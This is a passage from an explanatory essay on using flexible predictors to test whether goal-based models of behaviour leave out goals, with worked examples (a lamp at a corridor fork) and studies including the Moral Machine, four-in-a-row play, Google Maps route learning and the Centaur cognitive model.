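| Model | Typical probability of the chosen option | Loss (nats per choice) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best standard model | 60.6% | 0.501 | 0.120 |
| Any rule for updating an option's value from its own reward | 60.8% | 0.498 | 0.116 |
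| Updates that also depend on the other options | 65.4% | 0.425 | 0.043 |
| Updates that depend on a flexible memory of past rewards or choices | 68.3% | 0.381 | 0 |
| Unconstrained network | 68.3% | 0.381 | – |

The whole gap closed without adding a goal, since every version of the model assumed that people want only points. Making the update rule more flexible closed about 3 percent of the gap, and the network learned a rule much like the standard one. Letting the model take the other options into account closed 61 percent, and flexible memory closed the remaining 36 percent.

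This seems to conflict with Ji-An and colleagues' finding that tiny networks beat standard models with the same number of remembered quantities. But in the tiny networks, the value of one option could influence the value of another, as it did for the monkey. Eckstein and colleagues' first network didn't allow this, and predictions improved sharply once they allowed it. Both studies therefore suggest that standard models go wrong by treating options separately.

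The simulations also show that the standard approach misses two patterns in people's choices. People in the experiment chose each of the four options once in four consecutive choices 5.4 times on average, compared with 2.7 times for the network with only a free update rule and 4.6 times for the one with flexible memory. People also preferred an option whose payoff had just risen to one whose payoff had just fallen, as if they expected the trend to continue. Standard models predict the reverse because they average over past rewards.

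Individual differences may still account for part of the gap. Eckstein and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone, and a model with a flexible memory can infer from a person's early choices what kind of learner they are. The researchers acknowledge this but point out that the memory also tracked changes within the same person. One component of the memory, which reflects how strongly someone currently responds to reward, predicted how quickly they would choose, although the model had no data on response times.

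### Can a habit hide a goal?

A flexible, goal-free part of a model can close a gap that a missing goal caused. Eckstein and colleagues' model learns the runs through all four options in a part that receives only past choices, so the model treats them as a habit. But the researchers interpret these runs as brief periods of exploration, when people check whether another option has become better. Someone who does this wants information, perhaps for its own sake or to win more points later. If they want it for its own sake, the observer's list of goals is missing one, and the habit part hides the omission.

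At the fork with the lamp, adding a reflex to the model closes the gap by the same amount as adding a new reward. A goal-free part of the model with enough capacity and all the inputs is an unconstrained predictor, so it closes every gap, whatever the cause. A reward function that can copy any policy has the same problem.

Two models with different assumptions predict people's choices between gambles almost equally well. The mixture of theories assumes that people assign values to outcomes, and has a squared error of 0.0114. The main model in *A Random Rule Model* has no values to estimate, and has an error of 0.0117. It combines 12 simple rules, such as "choose the gamble with the better worst outcome", and learns only when people use each one. An observer who started with flexible values would conclude that people's preferences change with the situation, while one who started with rules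 would conclude that people switch between shortcuts.

Learned noise can hide a goal in the same way. Two of the 12 rules, "always choose the left gamble" and "always choose the right gamble", are meant to represent inattention, and together they carry 54 percent of the weight in the fitted model. *A Random Rule Model* acknowledges that some of this weight may reflect prediction errors that the other rules couldn't explain. Any goal behind those choices would be counted as inattention.

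The order in which the observer adds parts therefore affects the conclusion. Suppose the original gap is 0.12 nats per decision, and different additions to the goal model leave these gaps:

| Goal model | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.12 |
| With habits | 0.04 |
| With a free reward function | 0.03 |
| With both | 0.01 |

If the observer adds habits first, they seem to explain 0.08 nats of the gap, which leaves 0.03 for the reward function. If the observer frees the reward function first, it seems to explain 0.09 nats, which leaves 0.02 for habits. Either part could account for the same 0.06 nats, so the observer may miss a real goal by adding habits first, or infer a goal that doesn't exist by freeing the reward function first.

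It makes sense to start with the controls that don't have this problem. The observer should first remove any leaks, check that the search has found the best goal model, and give both models the same information, then raise the predictor's capacity until the gap levels off, preferably with more than one kind of predictor. After that, the observer should free the reward function and add goal-free parts, in both orders, and report the overlap as unexplained. If there is time for only one order, an observer who is more worried about overlooking a goal than about a false alarm should free the reward function first.

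Limiting what the goal-free parts of a model can do also helps. Eckstein and colleagues' habit part doesn't receive the rewards, so it can't directly learn a preference that depends on how many points an option gave. A single parameter for repeating the last choice can mask less of a missing goal's effect than a network that stores the whole history.

*Theory-based residual neural networks* (2020) offers a more gradual way to limit the flexible part, by mixing a theory with a neural network:

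value of an option = (1 − δ) · value from the theory + δ · value from the network

The prediction depends only on the theory at δ = 0 and only on the network at δ = 1. An observer could use a goal model as the theory and raise δ gradually to see how much flexibility it takes to close the gap. This works only if something limits the size of the network's output, since the network could otherwise make up for a small δ by producing larger numbers.

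The observer can also estimate habits in situations where the suspected goal can't matter, then hold those estimates fixed. If a mouse turns left 60 percent of the time in an empty maze, the observer can build that bias into the goal model before adding cheese. If the mouse then turns left more often, the increase needs another explanation.

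## How do the amount of data and a change of environment alter the gap?

A predictor with enough capacity to represent a pattern still has to learn it from data. If it has too little data, or data from a different environment, the gap can be zero or negative even when the goal-based model is missing a goal.

### The cost of learning

Suppose an agent goes right with probability p in some situation, and a predictor estimates this probability as p̂ from n decisions. The extra loss from using the estimate is approximately

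(p̂ − p)² / ( 2p(1 − p) )

The average value of (p̂ − p)² is p(1 − p)/n, so the average extra loss is 1/(2n), whatever p is. If a lookup table covers d equally common situations, each estimate uses only n/d decisions, and the average extra loss becomes

cost of learning ≈ d / (2n) nats per decision

The same formula holds for other "regular" models, in which each setting of the d parameters gives different predictions, as long as the model can represent the agent's behavior and n is much larger than d. The table also needs slight smoothing, because the loss is infinite if something happens that the table gave zero probability. A goal model usually has so few parameters that estimating them adds negligible loss, so the expected gap is roughly the misfit minus d/(2n).

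At the fork with the lamp, a table with one entry for each state of the lamp loses only 0.01 nats after 100 decisions. A predictor with 1,000 parameters needs 1,000 / (2 × 0.193), or about 2,600, decisions to match the goal model, and about 26,000 to show 90 percent of the gap.

| Training decisions | Cost of learning 1,000 parameters | Expected gap, lamp on half the time | Expected gap, lamp on one time in ten |
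|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.250 | −0.057 | −0.177 |
| 2,600 | 0.192 | 0.001 | −0.119 |
| 5,000 | 0.100 | 0.093 | −0.027 |
| 10,000 | 0.050 | 0.143 | 0.023 |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 0.188 | 0.068 |

The agent's behavior is the same in every row, and only the amount of data the predictor has about it changes. The figures in the first two rows are rough because n isn't much larger than d.

The formula also explains why the lookup table for made-up coin flips did worse than guessing when Fudenberg and colleagues gave it a tenth of their data. Each of the 128 entries then had about 17 sequences, so estimation error added about 0.03 nats per flip to the prediction loss, while using the pattern in the flips reduced it by less than 0.02.

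Neural networks aren't regular statistical models, because many settings of their weights give the same predictions. Learning the weights from limited data often adds much less prediction error than one would expect from the number of parameters, so the observer has to measure the added error.

An observer could reduce the amount of real data the predictor needs by training it first on simulated agents that pursue the listed goals, then on the real agent. The predictor would then only have to learn where the real agent departs from the goal model. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* uses a similar method to predict the prices of financial options. It trains a neural network on data simulated from an economic model, then on real data. The resulting network predicts much better than either the economic model or a network trained only on real data. If the observer trains the predictor too briefly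 on the real agent, however, it will stay close to the goal model and the gap will be too small.

### Plotting the gap against the amount of data

The observer can test whether a predictor needs more data by training it on an eighth, a quarter, half and all of the training trajectories, refitting the goal models each time and scoring every model on the same test set. Liang suggests varying the amount of data this way when an economic model looks nearly complete, since a flexible predictor might still beat it if trained on more data.

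If the d/(2n) formula holds, doubling the data halves the cost of learning. The observer can then estimate what the gap would be with unlimited data:

eventual gap ≈ 2 × (gap with all the data) − (gap with half the data)

With 1,000 parameters, the expected gap at the fork is −0.057 nats after 2,000 decisions and 0.068 after 4,000. The formula gives 2 × 0.068 + 0.057 = 0.193, which is correct. Real curves are noisy and may not follow the formula, so it is safer to use several points and treat the result as a rough estimate.

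If the gap is still rising at the largest amount of data, the measured value is probably too low. If it has leveled off above zero, more data of the same kind won't change it much. If it levels off near zero, the list of goals may be complete, or the predictor may have too little capacity or lack an important input, such as the lamp. A small gap is evidence that the list is complete only if the same predictor, with the same amount of data, can detect a goal that the observer has deliberately left off the list in a simulation.

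A study of taxi drivers shows that the sign of the gap can depend on the goal model. Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, used 24,470 trips on a network of 712 road segments in Shanghai. They trained models on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 trips and tested them on other trips, using measures that included the log-probability of the routes drivers took. A behavioral-cloning network predicted significantly better than a conventional goal model whose reward was a weighted sum of road features, but inverse reinforcement learning with a neural-network reward consistently beat the cloning network. The cloning network's results were unstable when it was trained on few trips and became more stable as the number of trips grew.

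The gap was positive for the simple reward and negative for the flexible one. The flexible reward could depend on the road, the turn and the position of the destination, which probably lets it reproduce almost any habit a driver has, so the negative gap doesn't show that it captures what drivers want. The two methods also used similar networks to predict turns, so the difference may come from how they were trained. Cloning treats each turn as a separate example, while the other method also learns from complete simulated trips. Cloning directly maximizes the log-probability of the training trips, so its worse score on new trips suggests overfitting.

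### More data of the wrong kind

The d/(2n) formula assumes that the training and test data come from the same mix of situations. In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) studied what can happen when they don't, using a simulated robot car in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, and a simulated human driver follows in the middle or left lane. The robot does best by merging left in front of the driver, who will slow down to avoid a collision.

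The driver plans five steps ahead, weighing the distance to the other car, the distance to the lane edges, forward progress, smooth control and staying on the road. The robot predicts the driver's actions with one of two models. The goal-based model already includes these five features and the way the driver plans, and learns only how much each feature matters. The black-box model is a neural network that predicts the driver's actions from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. Both models start with data in which the driver is alone on the road.

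The goal-based model led the robot to merge in front of the driver before the model had any data on the two cars together, because it already included the driver's wish to avoid collisions. The black-box model didn't learn this from recordings of the driver near a robot moving at constant speed. It didn't learn it from the robot's own driving either, because the robot began by letting the driver pass, so the data never showed the driver making room. The black-box model matched the goal-based one only when Swamy and colleagues added data from a robot that already had the best plan, and even then it needed about ten times as much data.

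Swamy and colleagues then altered the driver in eight ways that the goal-based model didn't allow for. Some drivers had blind spots, planned only one step ahead or panicked when a car came close, and another wanted to stay ahead of the robot. The clearest case of a missing goal was a driver who disliked having a car in their blind spot, because the model had no feature for this. With little data, the goal-based model predicted all the altered drivers better than the black-box model did. With enough data, the black-box model caught up in most cases, but it never overtook the goal-based one.

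The missing goal may still have left a predictive gap. Swamy and colleagues measured the robot's reward, not the likelihood of the driver's actions, and wrong predictions sometimes led to more reward. For example, the goal-based model overestimated how much the driver who wanted to stay ahead would slow down. The robot planned only a short distance ahead, and this mistake led it to merge in front of the driver, which earned more reward later. The black-box model may have predicted this driver better and still earned less. Swamy and colleagues expect that black-box models would usually earn more in the end, given enough suitable data.

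The study is therefore better evidence about how much data a flexible predictor needs than about the size of the gap. It also shows that an observer shouldn't judge a list of goals by how useful the resulting predictions are. In an earlier version of the task, the robot tried to get a driver ahead of it to move out of the way, and almost any wrong prediction still led to the right plan.

Swamy and colleagues also took models trained on the original driver and tested them on the altered drivers. The goal-based model generally held up better, but both models did about as well as before on the driver who cared about blind spots, because that driver behaved much like the original. If a missing goal rarely changes behavior in the test environment, the gap may be tiny however much data the observer collects.

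The observer may have to create situations in which the goal would matter. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) tested AI agents that cook with a partner in a video game. They designed unusual situations, such as a partner who stops moving or a counter full of objects. No agent trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65 percent on these tests, and the agents' average reward in ordinary games poorly predicted their scores. Averaging a predictor's score over ordinary behavior can hide rare failures in the same way.

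### Rearranging the corridors

Changing the environment can also help show what causes a gap. If the cause is a missing goal, a model with that goal added should predict where the agent goes when the routes change, whereas a reflex would make the agent repeat its old movement.

This helps to separate the three explanations for why the agent at the fork goes left when the lamp is on. In one test, the observer crosses the corridors beyond the fork, so that the left entrance leads to the item and the right entrance leads to where the left corridor used to end. In a second test, the observer leaves the corridors as they were but removes the item. The agent knows about the change in both tests, and β is still ln 2.

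| Explanation for going left | Probability of left with the lamp on, corridors crossed | Probability of left with the lamp on, item removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wants something at the end of the old left corridor | 20% | 94% |
| Turns left by reflex | 80% | 80% |
| Believes the lamp moves the item to the end of the old left corridor | 20% | 50% |

Crossing the corridors separates the reflex from the other two explanations. If the agent has the missing goal, a model with that goal has a loss of 0.500 nats per decision in the crossed corridors, averaged over lamp on and lamp off, while a model with the reflex has a loss of 0.916. After eight decisions, the expected likelihood ratio is more than 20 in favor of the goal.

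Removing the item distinguishes the missing goal from the false belief. An agent that only wants the item no longer has a reason to prefer either corridor. An agent that wants the other thing is even more likely to go left, because the item no longer draws it to the right.

The observer could also block the left corridor just past its entrance and open a detour from the right corridor to the left corridor's far end. An agent that wants what is at the far end should take the detour, while one that turns left by reflex would enter the dead end.

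Such tests also identify rewards that only copy the agent's policy. The reward log π is higher for turning left when the lamp is on, wherever that leads, so it gives the same wrong prediction in the crossed corridors as the reflex does.

The tests work only if the agent knows what has changed. An agent with a goal may keep going left until it discovers the new layout. But if the observer waits too long, an agent without the goal may learn a new habit. Some reflexes also transfer to the new layout. If a smell from the end of the old left corridor attracts the agent when the lamp is on, the agent will follow it through the crossed corridors without planning a route. The observer then needs another test, such as moving the smell without moving its source.

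### Why the gap must be measured again

An unconstrained predictor can fail in the new environment even if the pattern it learned comes from a goal. At the original fork, the predictor learned that the agent usually goes left when the lamp is on and goes right when the lamp is off. If the agent has the missing goal, it does the opposite in the crossed corridors. The old predictor's loss is then 1.332 nats per decision, compared with 0.693 for the original goal model, so the gap is −0.639.

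The goal is still missing from the observer's list. If the observer retrains the predictor on data from the crossed corridors, the predictor's loss falls to 0.500 and the gap returns to 0.193. If the agent has the reflex instead of the missing goal, the new gap is zero, because the reflex and the item now both lead the agent left. The original goal model, refitted with β = ln 2, predicts this behavior perfectly even though it doesn't include the reflex.

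Economists have found similar failures in data on people. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) studied how people value lotteries with two possible payoffs. The data came from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers, averaging about 2,750 valuations per group. The paper compared expected utility and prospect theory with two flexible methods, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and kernel regression.

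When the models were trained and tested on the same group, both flexible methods beat both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The advantage over prospect theory was small: its average error was 1.06 times that of the random forest, compared with 1.21 times for expected utility.

They then trained each model on one group and tested it on another. Because some groups are harder to predict than others, they divided each error by the lowest error any of the models achieved when fitted directly to the test group.

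| Error relative to the best fit in the new group | Prospect theory | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 95th percentile | 2.62 | 6.42 |

Both models did well in the easiest transfers, but the random forest did much worse in the hardest ones. The main cause seems to be a change in the lotteries rather than the people. In one of the 14 papers, participants in 30 countries faced almost identical lotteries. When Andrews and colleagues used only these groups, the theories and the flexible methods had about the same range of transfer errors.

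They illustrate the problem with a lottery that pays $10 or nothing with equal probability, which people value at $3. Expected utility and a decision tree that always predicts $3 can both fit this value. A second lottery pays $20 with probability 0.1 and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. Expected utility predicts almost $11, while the tree still predicts $3.

The gap therefore depends on the range of lotteries in the training data. In three of the groups, every lottery had the same two payoffs and only the probabilities varied. When Andrews and colleagues trained the models on one of these groups, the random forest's error on other groups was about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times for the other training groups. The difference between the theories and the flexible methods also shrank when the training data covered three groups instead of one.

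Andrews and colleagues take the poor transfer as evidence that the flexible methods' small advantage within a group came from patterns specific to that group. They may be right, but poor transfer alone doesn't prove it. The predictor at the fork failed when the corridors changed, even though the pattern it had learned came from a lasting goal. A better test is to identify the pattern, add it to the theory, and see whether the extended theory predicts the new group better. The observer should also retrain the flexible method on the new group to measure the gap there.

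Models with more structure don't always transfer well either. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) fitted interpretable models to language models' decisions in several environments, then tested them in a new one. Across seven economic decision problems, the fitted models did substantially worse than models trained directly on the new environment, even though the environments had the same underlying structure. When a goal model fails to transfer, its goal or its assumptions about how the agent chooses may be wrong.

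### Route choice on real roads

A route-planning model has to transfer to trips that nobody has recorded. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) learned rewards partly for this reason. One reward function can serve every destination, while a lookup table of actions would need an entry for each combination of road segment and destination. With 200 million road segments, that is about 4 × 10^16 entries. The training trips contain only about 10 billion decisions, so almost all of the table would be empty.

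A neural network could share what it learns across destinations, as the cloning network did in Shanghai. But it would have to run at every step of every route request, which would take too much computation, according to the Google Maps study. The study therefore has no behavioral-cloning baseline and doesn't measure a predictive gap.

In a comparison across nine metropolitan areas, a reward function with more freedom predicted driving routes better. The best model with a neural-network reward based on road features had a loss of 3.590. Adding a separate reward for every road segment reduced the loss to 2.881 and raised the share of routes predicted exactly from 46.3 to 50.3 percent.

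Some of this improvement came from errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road, so the model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which offset the error. In Spokane, posts blocked a road that the map marked as drivable, and the model learned a large negative reward for it. An observer could have mistaken these rewards for new preferences, but the drivers were responding to actual road conditions that the map had wrong. The study's examples come from the segments with the largest learned rewards, so they don't show how much of the total improvement came from map errors.

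Here too, accuracy and loss can rank models differently. A version with segment rewards but no neural network predicted 49.3 percent of driving routes exactly, more than the neural network alone. But its loss was worse, at 26.748, probably because it assigned almost zero probability to some routes that drivers took.

Google Maps later used the approach on a large scale. The worldwide driving model predicted 15.9 percent more routes exactly than the fastest-route method with hand-tuned penalties. It consists of separate regional models, which were less accurate outside their own regions. The researchers attribute this to local preferences, though local map errors could have the same effect. The rewards for individual road segments can't transfer at all, since a new region has different segments.

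Changing only the destination is a milder test. In a Shanghai study, Zhao and Liang found that inverse reinforcement learning still predicted better than cloning and the conventional models when the destinations were absent from the training data. Its reward used the distance and number of turns to the destination, which mean the same thing for a new destination as for an old one.

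## Can the gap show what is missing?

A gap averaged over all of an agent's decisions shows that the goal models are missing something, but not what. To narrow it down, the observer can calculate the gap for each decision and look at the situations where it is largest. Psychologists have used this method to find faults in their models, and some now use language models to do this. This method can also reveal a missing goal that matters too rarely to affect the average much.

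### A lamp that is rarely on

Suppose the lamp at the fork is on for only one decision in a hundred. The agent responds to it as before, so it goes right 79.4 percent of the time overall. The best-fitting β is 0.67, barely below the 0.69 it would be without the lamp.

| | Share of decisions | Goal model's loss (nats per decision) | Perfect predictor's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp off | 99% | 0.5005 | 0.5004 | 0.0001 |
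| Lamp on | 1% | 1.310 | 0.500 | 0.810 |
| All decisions | 100% | 0.509 | 0.500 | 0.008 |

Decisions made when the lamp is on produce 99 percent of the total gap. On those decisions, the goal model gives a probability of 79 percent to the corridor that the agent takes only 20 percent of the time, and the gap is 0.81 nats. That is about a hundred times the average gap of 0.008 nats, which looks negligible, and the model is about 96 percent complete overall.

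The average hides this because it weights each group of decisions by how common it is:

average gap = 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.008

Grouping the decisions by whether the lamp is on reveals the missing pattern if each group is large enough. The gap on a single decision is the logarithm of the ratio of the predictor's probability for the chosen action to the goal model's. With the lamp on, the gap is 1.36 nats if the agent goes left and −1.38 nats if it goes right, so a single decision is weak evidence. In 1,000 decisions, the lamp is on about ten times, and the average gap over those decisions has a standard error of about 0.35 nats.

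Grouping also helps when the predictor is still learning. By the d/(2n) formula, a predictor with 1,000 parameters needs about 61,000 training decisions before its average gap turns positive. Long before that, it may predict the lamp-on decisions better than the goal model does.

### Why the largest errors are a poor guide

An observer who doesn't suspect the lamp might start by examining the goal model's worst predictions. In 1,000 decisions, the agent goes left about 206 times, and the goal model gives each of these turns a probability of 0.206. The lamp is on for only eight of them, and the other 198 are noise. The goal model's errors don't distinguish the eight from the rest.

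The gap between the two models distinguishes left turns made with the lamp on from those made with it off. The gap is 1.36 nats on each left turn with the lamp on. With the lamp off, it is −0.03 nats per left turn, because the predictor, like the goal-based model, gives those turns a low probability.

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) built a method on this comparison in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, where "regret" means error that a model could have avoided. Researchers train a flexible predictor on a large data set, fit a simple psychological model to the same data, and list the cases where the two models' predictions differ most. They then look for something these cases have in common, add it to the simple model, refit it, and repeat until the predictions agree.

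Their argument for comparing models with each other uses squared errors. Suppose many people answer each of many questions. Let y be the observed share of people who choose an option, π the true share, g the simple model's prediction and f the flexible predictor's. If the noise in y has variance σ², then

average of (y − g)² = average of (π − g)² + σ²

average of (f − g)² = average of (π − g)² + average of [ 2(π − g)(f − π) + (f − π)² ]

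Both comparisons estimate π − g, the simple model's true error. The comparison with the data adds noise, and the comparison with the predictor adds terms that depend on the predictor's error. More questions reduce the predictor's error but not the noise variance σ², so the predictor eventually becomes a better reference than the data.

More questions also make the largest raw errors more misleading. If 25 people answer each of 1,000 questions and the true share is always 50 percent, a typical observed share will be off by about 10 percentage points by chance, and the worst will be off by more than 30.

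Agrawal and colleagues checked the argument on data simulated from a known curve. Once the network's error fell below the noise, differences between the models tracked the true errors better than raw errors did. The true errors are unknown in real data, so the researchers considered the network ready to use when it predicted better than the other model (in effect, a positive gap).

### Moral choices about driverless cars

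Agrawal and colleagues applied the method to the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asks people whom a driverless car should spare when it can't avoid killing someone. The experiment collected about 40 million decisions from people in more than 200 countries. They used the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car has to hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

The "utilitarian" model gives a value to each of 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a female doctor or a dog. It adds up the values in each group and favors the group with the higher total, with soft-optimal noise. The "deontological" model ignores who the pedestrians are and penalizes a group if sparing it would require the car to swerve, or if the group is crossing illegally. A hybrid model combines these values and penalties, using 22 parameters. The neural network has more than 3,000 parameters and receives the same information,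 but can combine it in any way.

The hybrid predicted held-out dilemmas better than the network when both had little data, but the network overtook it as the data grew. Agrawal and colleagues then revised the hybrid four times.

| Model | Accuracy | Approximate loss (nats per decision) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | 63.0% | 0.652 | 0.152 |
| Utilitarian | 71.9% | 0.581 | 0.081 |
| Hybrid | 75.6% | 0.526 | 0.027 |
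| With six principles about kinds of character | 76.0% | 0.511 | 0.011 |
| With further principles of this kind | 76.4% | 0.510 | 0.010 |
| With combinations of two principles | 76.4% | 0.502 | 0.002 |
| With combinations of three principles | 76.8% | 0.500 | 0 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.500 | – |

The losses come from the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice a model's total loss plus twice its number of parameters. Agrawal and colleagues report the AIC per decision. With millions of decisions, the parameter term adds almost nothing, so half the reported value is roughly the loss per decision. Combining pairs of principles closed most of the remaining gap in loss without changing accuracy.

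The largest raw error shows why the researchers didn't start from the data. In one dilemma, the car was heading for four people, and swerving would kill a dog and three cats. According to the data, 99.4 percent of 649 participants let the people die. The hybrid predicted 11.5 percent and the network 16.8 percent. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3 and 25.5 percent of participants made that choice. Chance can't explain such a large difference with 649 answers, so something probably went wrong with the data for this dilemma. A researcher who tried to explain the result would have concluded that people value cats and dogs above humans.

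Many of the largest differences between the hybrid's and the network's predictions involved a person crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal crossing legally in the other lane. Most participants swerved and spared the person. The hybrid often predicted that they wouldn't, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a principle that favors people over animals whatever the circumstances.

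Another cluster of differences led the researchers to a principle that favors the young over the old. The designers of the Moral Machine had deliberately varied both contrasts, along with four others, without telling participants. Adding all six to the model closed almost 60 percent of the gap.

### Did the method find missing values?

Agrawal and colleagues tested three of the patterns in experiments with 2,086 new participants. They preregistered the experiments, publishing their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data.

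The revised model predicted choices between people and animals better, except when the person was a criminal. In the new experiment, participants chose between a dog and one of four people. They spared the criminal 11 to 28 percent less often than a homeless man, an old man or another adult man, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant.

Another concerned children who cross illegally, whom participants in the Moral Machine penalized less if they were alone than if an adult was crossing too. In the experiment, Agrawal and colleagues found three of the four differences they expected, and no significant difference in seven of the eight comparisons where they expected none.

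The third pattern appeared when there was no crossing signal, so nobody could tell whether the pedestrians were breaking the law. If the car was heading for someone whom participants tended to favor, such as an athlete rather than a large person, they treated that pedestrian as halfway between crossing legally and crossing illegally. If it was heading for someone they favored less, they treated the pedestrian almost as a lawbreaker. All eight comparisons came out as predicted.

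These experiments are good evidence that the patterns are real, but a real pattern doesn't necessarily reflect a missing value. The preference for people over animals is the best candidate, because no sum of individual values and the two penalties could reproduce it. But the recorded outcomes already included who lived and who died, so the preference could also be described as a more exact version of a value the model had. Participants may also have been using a shortcut, since looking for the side with people on it is quicker than adding up eight characters.

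The exception for criminals also fits a value. Criminals already had a separate weight in the model, and Agrawal and colleagues think that participants also denied them the protection they gave to other people. Their explanation for the children depends partly on a belief that a child doesn't understand the law and so deserves less blame. For the missing signal, they suggest that participants persuaded themselves that the less favored pedestrian was probably at fault. That would be a biased belief, driven by values already in the model.

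### A game in which everyone wants to win

Oh and Gobet cite a study that used a similar comparison on 82.8 million moves that 1.2 million people made while playing four-in-a-row. In this game, two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The people played against a program on a phone app.

The researchers started from a planning model that already assumes players want to win. It scores a position by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth, and looks ahead along the most promising lines of play. It sometimes overlooks a pattern, as people do. Earlier work had tested the model extensively.

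The researchers trained 25 networks with 5 to 80 layers to find out how predictable the moves were, continuing until larger networks predicted hardly any better. The largest network had a loss of 1.87 nats per move on held-out games and predicted 41.7 percent of moves correctly. The planning model had a loss of 2.17 and predicted 34.9 percent, so the gap was 0.30 nats per move.

Most positions after the opening occurred only once in the data, and a single move doesn't show what people usually do. The researchers therefore ranked positions by the KL divergence between the network's predictions and the model's, which doesn't depend on the move the player made. A large divergence shows only that the two sets of predictions differ, but the network scored better on held-out games, so it is probably right in most of these cases.

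The positions at the top of the list suggested three changes. People often open in a corner, especially the upper left, although this has no strategic value. The model also failed to block immediate threats, because it discarded dull-looking defensive moves before examining what would happen without them. People also seemed to value lines near the edge of the board that no longer had room for a fourth piece.

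Adding a preference for corners improved the predictions slightly, and giving extra weight to immediate threats improved them more. Together, these two changes reduced the loss by 0.031 nats, about 10 percent of the gap. Adding the impossible lines made the predictions worse by about 0.001 nats. Giving those lines a weight of zero would have avoided this, so the search evidently didn't quite find the model's best settings.

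None of these changes adds a goal that competes with winning. The corner openings look like a habit. The model already represented a player who wanted to avoid losing, and the extra weight on threats corrected how it searched for moves.

The other 90 percent of the gap remains unexplained. Some of it may come from differences between players. The planning model used the same parameters for everyone, while a network might recognize a beginner from a badly played position.

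### Handing the search to language models

The Moral Machine and four-in-a-row studies each needed millions of decisions from a single task. *Centaur* presents a model that has already learned from 160 experiments, so a researcher can use it as the reference for a small experiment of a similar kind. On participants it hadn't seen, the model's average loss was 0.44 nats per choice, compared with 0.56 for established psychological models.

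*Centaur* demonstrated this with an experiment in which participants chose the better of two products. Four experts approved or rejected each product, and participants knew that the experts were right 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time when they rated the two products differently. A language model generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more approvals and use the best expert to break ties. This rule had an AIC of 181.7, against 72.5 for Centaur's model (lower is better).

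The researchers looked at the ten choices with the largest gaps, and in all of them people had picked the product with fewer approvals because a better expert approved of it. The researchers then replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting approvals and following the best experts, and the AIC fell to 71.7. The improvement may be smaller than it looks. Each participant made 96 choices, for which guessing has an AIC of about 133. If the reported figures are averages per participant, the original rule did worse than guessing, which a well-fitted noise parameter should have prevented.

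In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) automated the revisions for the same experiment. Their program fits a simple model to each participant and picks out every choice that Centaur predicted better than the simple model by at least 0.05 nats. It sends these choices and the simple model's code to another language model, Qwen3-32B, which writes a new version of the simple model. The program repeats this five times.

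Binz and colleagues ran it ten times from each of three starting rules. After five rounds, the average AIC was 80.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur's model, a difference of about 0.04 nats per choice. The best model reached 71.7. Many of the new models gave extra weight to the best expert, much as the researchers had done by hand. All the new models assume that people are trying to pick the better product, so here too the revisions changed the strategy but not the goal.

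The threshold of 0.05 nats can select choices that need no explanation. Suppose someone picks product A 80 percent of the time. The simple model correctly gives A a probability of 0.80, and the reference gives it 0.85. Whenever the person picks A, the reference leads by 0.06 nats and the program passes the choice to Qwen3-32B. But the reference trails by 0.29 nats whenever the person picks B, so on average it predicts slightly worse than the simple model. The program doesn't pass those choices to Qwen3-32B. Averaging the gap over all similar choices before applying the threshold would avoid this problem.

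### How good a reference is Centaur?

How much a per-decision gap reveals depends on the predictor used to measure it. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* finds that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of people's choices. Centaur beat psychological models even without a description of the task, but on other tasks it did worse than those models when it couldn't see earlier choices. If so, its largest gaps may reflect people's tendency to repeat or alternate choices and reveal little about what they want.

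Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on four tasks. It still beat the psychological models on all four when they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". It beat them on two of the four even when the text contained only past choices. Its predictions were better with the original text in every case, so it does use some information besides past choices.

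Both critiques rely on a handful of tasks. Oh and Gobet's tests on 27 experiments, in which similar models did worse than guessing from past choices alone, suggest that the problem is less general. They conclude instead that such a model is a trustworthy reference only for the kinds of experiment in its training data. After training, their eight main models all had losses between 0.509 and 0.537 nats on those kinds of experiment, as if they had reached a ceiling, but their losses on 18 new experiments ranged from 0.788 to 1.033 nats.

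Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had the Centaur model make its own choices instead of predicting a person's. In one task, one option paid off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and the odds swapped after 50 choices. The model often adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that now paid off only 20 percent of the time. *Centaur* had reported humanlike behavior in its own simulations, though mostly on other tasks and measures.

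An observer only needs a reference to predict well, not to behave well on its own. But Namazova and colleagues explain how a model can predict well for the wrong reason. A model that repeats the last choice will predict most of a person's choices in this task and go wrong mainly when the person switches. Those few choices are the best evidence that the person wants the reward, and the average score hides them just as it hides the lamp.

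*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur describes behavior without proposing any mechanism of thought. The objection matters to anyone who wants a theory of the mind, but measuring a gap doesn't require a mechanism.

### Checking the explanation on fresh data

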